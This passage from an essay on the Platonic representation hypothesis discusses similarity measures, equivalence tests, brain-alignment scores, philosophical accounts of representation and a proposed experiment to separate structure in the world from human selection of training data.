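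Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to find waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. When they changed the activations along the directions the probes found while the model answered questions about months, the answers moved towards the month that matched the new sum. They also copied part of the activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum from the months question, or that sum plus 100.

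The number waves therefore affect the model's answers, but the circle of months does not seem to take part in the addition. The researchers had to amplify the waves tenfold, so the waves may not control the answer on their own. Repeating the intervention on Fu's 300-million-weight models, after fine-tuning them on addition, could show whether models with more readable remainders also use them more.

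Numbers are unusually easy to test in these ways because the correct remainder for every token and the relevant periods are known in advance. Fu and colleagues leave open whether spikes can also appear without readable classes for days, months and other cyclic concepts. For a concept such as "dog" or "goodness", a researcher would first have to decide what a probe should be able to read.

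## Judging what a result shows

Most convergence experiments have no answer key like the known remainders of numbers, so the researcher has to work out from a set of similarity scores which explanations they count against. Going through the same checks each time makes it harder to read a favourite answer into the scores:

1. Check that the score had room to move. Networks that differ only in seed should score well above both the shuffled and the untrained baselines.
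2. For each factor, calculate how far similarity falls below that ceiling, with an interval that counts networks rather than pairs.
3. Compare the interval with a margin chosen before the experiment, the largest fall that would be too small to matter.
4. See whether the fall depends on the other factors.
5. Repeat the comparison with a measure that ignores different properties.
6. List what all the networks still had in common.

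| Outcome | What it weakens | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Explanations that rely on a factor that changed, over the range tried | Structure in the world; anything all the networks still shared, such as human-selected data; an artefact of measurement, if the score had no room to move |
| A shift with one factor | An artefact of measurement; structure in the world as the whole story, if the new setting supplied the same information | Any of the other explanations for the similarity that remains |
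| A shift only for a combination | The idea that the networks need one particular shared factor to be alike | Two shared factors, either of which is enough to keep the networks alike |
| A shift on one measure only | Convergence on the property that this measure tracks | Convergence on the properties that the other measures track |

When changing one factor shifts the similarity between representations, the size of the shift matters as well as its existence. If similarity falls by only a third of the range between chance and the ceiling, that factor doesn't explain most of the similarity. A change of architecture needs an extra check, because a wider layer can raise CKA regardless of what the networks have learned.

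A study that changes one factor at a time can easily miss an effect that appears only when two factors change together. Suppose similarity is 0.80 when two networks share their data, their objective or both, and 0.50 when they share neither. Such a study would find no effect of either factor, although changing both lowers similarity by 0.30. Gokce and Schrimpf found a milder interaction, in which the objective affected a small vision transformer's progress much more than a ResNet-50's.

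A shift on one measure may mean only that a new objective has rescaled the distances. Shi and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which two networks learn from the same kind of pairs with different contrastive losses. With enough data, a squared distance D in the first network corresponds to

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

in the second, where t is a temperature. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 0.2 and 2 become about 0.36 and 1.73, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than fivefold. The order of the distances never changes, so nearest-neighbour overlap is perfect, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the networks see. Giving both networks the same objective closes the gap. Some of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions, so it offers a possible explanation for a split between measures rather than a default one.

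*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* examines a split of this kind between vision and language models. Its measure counts a shared neighbour for less if the two networks disagree about its distance, with the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the scaled distances and a smaller τ is stricter. Similarity fell as τ shrank, and so did its growth with model size. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related much more than on distances. The direction of this result is plausible, but the settings are severe. At τ = 0.01, which the paper calls moderate, a 10% disagreement about distance cuts the weight to below 0.0001. Two copies of one model might fail such a test, so these scores need a ceiling from different seeds.

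Two measures can also agree because they measure nearly the same thing. The paper reports convergence on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the stimuli, and treats this as evidence of global structure. Shi and colleagues found that links between nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the shared links in the model pairs they studied.

### A margin for "no effect"

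Suppose a team decides in advance that a change of 0.05 in similarity would matter. It then changes the objective, and similarity falls by 0.02, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.08 to a fall of 0.12. The interval includes zero, so the fall is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes falls more than twice as large as the 0.05 threshold, so the team can't conclude that the objective has no effect. The effect could be negligible or important.

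In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the margin, rather than that there is no effect. The team has to rule out both a fall of 0.05 or more and a rise of 0.05 or more. At the usual 5% level, the test passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Here the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.10, so the test fails at both ends. If the estimate stayed at 0.02, the team would need roughly eight times as many independent runs to pass.

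A fall can also be statistically significant but negligible by the team's own standard, as it would be with an interval from 0.01 to 0.03. The team has to set the margin before seeing the data, since afterwards anyone could choose one wide enough for the fall to count as negligible.

### What the networks still share

Even a result that passes this test holds only over the range tried. The seven web datasets behind the CLIP models differ much less from one another than photographs differ from microscope images, so similar scores across the seven are weak evidence about data in general. If similarity stays level as the changes become more extreme, we can reasonably expect the same a little further out. For training data, the most extreme changes already reduce similarity, at least as measured by how well networks predict the brain. Raugel and colleagues' networks trained on satellite and cell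 images scored below the one trained on human-centred images.

Networks can also share a factor that nobody recorded. A self-supervised vision model and a language model differ in architecture, objective, dataset and type of input, yet both usually learn from material that people put on the web. *Back into Plato's Cave* notes that overlapping internet data can be expected to produce agreement about broad categories. But cars appear on the web both because people choose to post them and because cars exist, so such agreement doesn't help to decide whether it comes from human selection or from structure in the world.

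Testing networks on distinctions that people mostly ignore would be more informative. A team could choose species of lichen that differ as much in shape and colour as breeds of dog do, and give every network the same number of pictures of each. If the networks agreed about the dogs but not the lichens, the way people select and describe things would be a likely cause. If they agreed equally about both, that would be evidence that the agreement comes from structure in the world.

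### The reply from the limit of scale

Defenders of convergence can say that many of the differences in earlier sections come from networks their claim doesn't cover. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems trained to do many tasks well. They accept that a network that only predicts protein structures, or only keeps a car in its lane, may find shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality. They also suggest that when two inputs contain different information, the information they share and the capacity of the models limit how closely the representations can align. On this view, neither a network trained only on faces nor a small LSTM is a counterexample.

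The reply is consistent with the original hypothesis, which attributed convergence to scale and task variety. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. But no result from a finite network can refute a claim about a limit. To be testable, the hypothesis has to predict how similarity changes as models improve.

*Back into Plato's Cave* used 55 language models to test whether stronger, more recent models continued the original trend between a language model's ability and its alignment with a vision model. The trend did not continue on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, where R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative R² means that the trend predicted the new models' alignment worse than their average alignment would have. The trend partly held on two measures closer to ordinary language prediction, with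 R² of 0.30 and 0.49.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suggest that poor captions hid the trend for more capable language models to align better with vision models. They compared 21 language models with a DINOv3 vision model and measured ability with a test of general knowledge. Ability and alignment correlated at 0.46 on the original study's short, noisy Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 when a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Ability in mathematics did not correlate significantly with alignment.

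These results are more compatible than they look. Herbst and colleagues included old, weak models such as BLOOMZ, so their correlation could be high even if the newest models had levelled off. The 21 models also come from only six families, so they are not as independent as the p-values require. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested the newest models directly, but on the noisy captions. Running its extrapolation on the detailed captions would be a better test than either. Improving the vision and language models together would also help, but *Back into Plato's Cave* leaves that for future work.

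Neither study found that the gap between modalities had closed. Huh and colleagues left open whether their highest nearest-neighbour overlap, 0.16 out of 1, was strong or weak. Herbst and colleagues measured just over 0.3 for the best pairs of a vision model and a language model on good captions, compared with about 0.5 for pairs within one modality. The 0.3 is a stronger result than it looks, because it exceeds the overlap between CLIP's image and text representations, which CLIP was trained to match.

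The cap on shared information could explain the remaining gap, since even good captions leave things out. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested this by lengthening captions for ImageNet pictures to up to 500 words. Agreement stopped rising at 100–250 words. By then it had reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on representational similarity analysis, which here compared the full ordering of distances. This is evidence that the cap doesn't explain the whole gap, but it isn't conclusive, because a language model wrote the captions and may leave out the same kinds of detail at any length.

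Evidence that similarity levels off well below the score for networks that differ only in seed would count against the hypothesis. Suppose broad, capable networks are trained on equally informative inputs, and their similarity goes from 0.30 to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.44 with successive tenfold increases in computation. Each gain is half the previous one, so if the pattern continues, similarity will approach about 0.46. Suppose also that networks that differ only in seed score 0.80. If the uncertainty about the 0.46 is small, the networks in the first group are converging on partly different representations. Nothing in the original argument predicts that the curve will turn upwards later, though a defender could still claim that it will.

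### Brains as an outside standard

Some researchers compare networks with an outside standard, such as the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the Platonic representation, then whatever makes models converge, such as scale, should also make them more like brains. This test works only if different kinds of model get different brain scores.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. The table gives some of the representational similarity analysis scores for V4, a middle stage of visual processing. A score of 1 means that the model resembles a person's V4 as closely as another person's V4 does.

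| Model | What it learned to do | V4 score |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | Recognise altered copies of ImageNet pictures | 0.44 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Match web images with captions | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 classifier | Name the objects in ImageNet pictures | 0.42 |
| VGGT, a transformer | Work out 3D structure from views of a scene | 0.42 |
| V-JEPA 2, four versions | Predict hidden parts of videos | 0.25–0.53 |
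| Taskonomy ResNet-50 | Name objects in pictures of building interiors | 0.13 |

The first four models differ in objective and data, and one also differs in architecture, but their scores are almost the same. The scores of the four versions of V-JEPA 2, which share an objective, vary far more. Similar brain scores are therefore poor evidence that two models work alike. The scores seem useful for ruling out poor candidates, since the Taskonomy networks did worse than all the others, but not for choosing among good ones.

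Höfling and colleagues called a model "effectively equivalent" to the best one if its average fell within the best model's 95% interval. This rule has no margin set in advance, and noisier data make it easier to meet, whereas they make a proper equivalence test harder to pass. Scanning fewer people, for example, would widen the interval and make more models count as equivalent. The near-ties in the table are real similarities between scores, but the number of "equivalent" models depends partly on the size of the study.

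To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues looked at 19 brain regions together. One person's V1 resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others, which gives V1 a profile of 19 scores. A model layer that matches V1 should have a similar profile. A layer that resembles every region equally may be useful for prediction, but it does not behave like V1 in particular. The profiles were consistent across people, and no model matched them as well as another person's brain did. Several V-JEPA 2 models scored high on single regions but matched the profiles poorly.

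Comparing profiles is a stricter test, but the brain is still not a neutral standard for structure in the world. The ten people grew up among the same kinds of roads, pets and furniture that appear in the training sets, and people also filmed the videos. A model could match both the scores and the profiles because its training data come from the same human environment.

### What "representation" means

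A similarity score also does not show whether a network uses the structure it shares with another. Llama apparently does not use its circular representation of months when it adds months, so finding the same circle in a second model would not show that the two calculate dates in the same way.

Landau and Keren (2026) make a broader criticism in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Engineers call any internal encoding of an input a representation. Philosophers usually also require it to be about something, and so to be capable of being wrong. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers the activity that dogs normally trigger. We would like to say that the system mistook the horse for a dog, but the activity correlates just as well with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and on that reading the system made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and finding more correlations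 can't solve it.

A convergence experiment can show that two networks agree without showing which feature they share. If nearly every cow in the test pictures stands on grass, the networks may agree because both detect cows or because both detect pasture, and their CKA could be the same in either case.

One philosophical answer is that what a state represents depends on its function in the system. Some versions require that function to come from evolution, which would exclude neural networks, but Nicholas Shea's version allows it to come from learning. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying which later parts of a network use an activation and how this use helps the network succeed at a task. In the example, a researcher could test both networks on cows on beaches and on fields without cows, then change the shared direction in each network and see whether both stop answering "cow".

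The criticism is strong against the claim that networks recover reality itself, but weaker against the more modest claim that they learn a shared statistical model of their observations, a reading that Landau and Keren recognise. Huh and colleagues leave room for the modest claim, since they allow an "event" in their derivation to be anything that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". Bangachev and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic object" would be.

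Landau and Keren also cite the calibration in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* as evidence that large models can look aligned because of accidental correlations. Shi and colleagues object to that calibration, so the disappearance of the trend in CKA is no longer good support for the philosophical argument.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment that separates structure in the world from human selection would reduce human choice in steps, using five sources of training data:

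- **People's photographs**, with the place and time of each one recorded.
- **Random views of the same places**, from a camera pointed in a random direction at a random time.
- **Random places**, photographed at coordinates drawn by chance from the world's land.
- **Laser scans** of those random places, which record distances instead of light and colour.
- **Scrambled photographs**, which keep the balance of coarse and fine detail but contain no recognisable objects.

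The team would combine each of these sources with two objectives that need no human labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a recording and recognising when two recordings come from the same place. It would also use two architectures, a convolutional network and a transformer. With five seeds per combination, this would take 100 runs. Running everything at three sizes would take 300 runs and address the reply about scale.

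The team would record new test scenes with the camera and the scanner together. People would choose some of the scenes, and the others would come from random places. Each network would receive the recording from its own kind of sensor, much as a vision model receives a picture and a language model receives its caption.

| Networks compared | If structure in the world explains similarity | If human selection does | If shared training setup does |
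|---|---|---|---|
| People's photographs and random places, with the same objective and architecture | High | Low | High |
| Random photographs and laser scans, with different objectives and architectures | High for properties that both sensors record | Low | Low |
| People's photographs and scrambled photographs, with the same objective and architecture | Low | Low | High |

Each explanation predicts a different column. Every network in the experiment would be trained by gradient descent, so the scrambled photographs also test whether gradient descent alone makes networks alike. If it does, networks trained on scrambled photographs should be alike too.

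Some results would still be hard to interpret. Random places include a lot of desert, forest and farmland, so networks trained on them might differ from the others because their training data was less varied. The random views of places that people photographed help to test this, because they change the framing and timing but keep the locations. Laser scans contain no colour, so the team should score shape and distance separately rather than giving one overall score. It should also change the shared directions inside the networks to check whether the networks use them.

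The experiment could not remove human influence completely, because people would still build the sensors and write the rule for choosing places. But choosing coordinates at random would avoid the kind of preference that the human-selection explanation depends on, such as recording birthday parties more often than drains.
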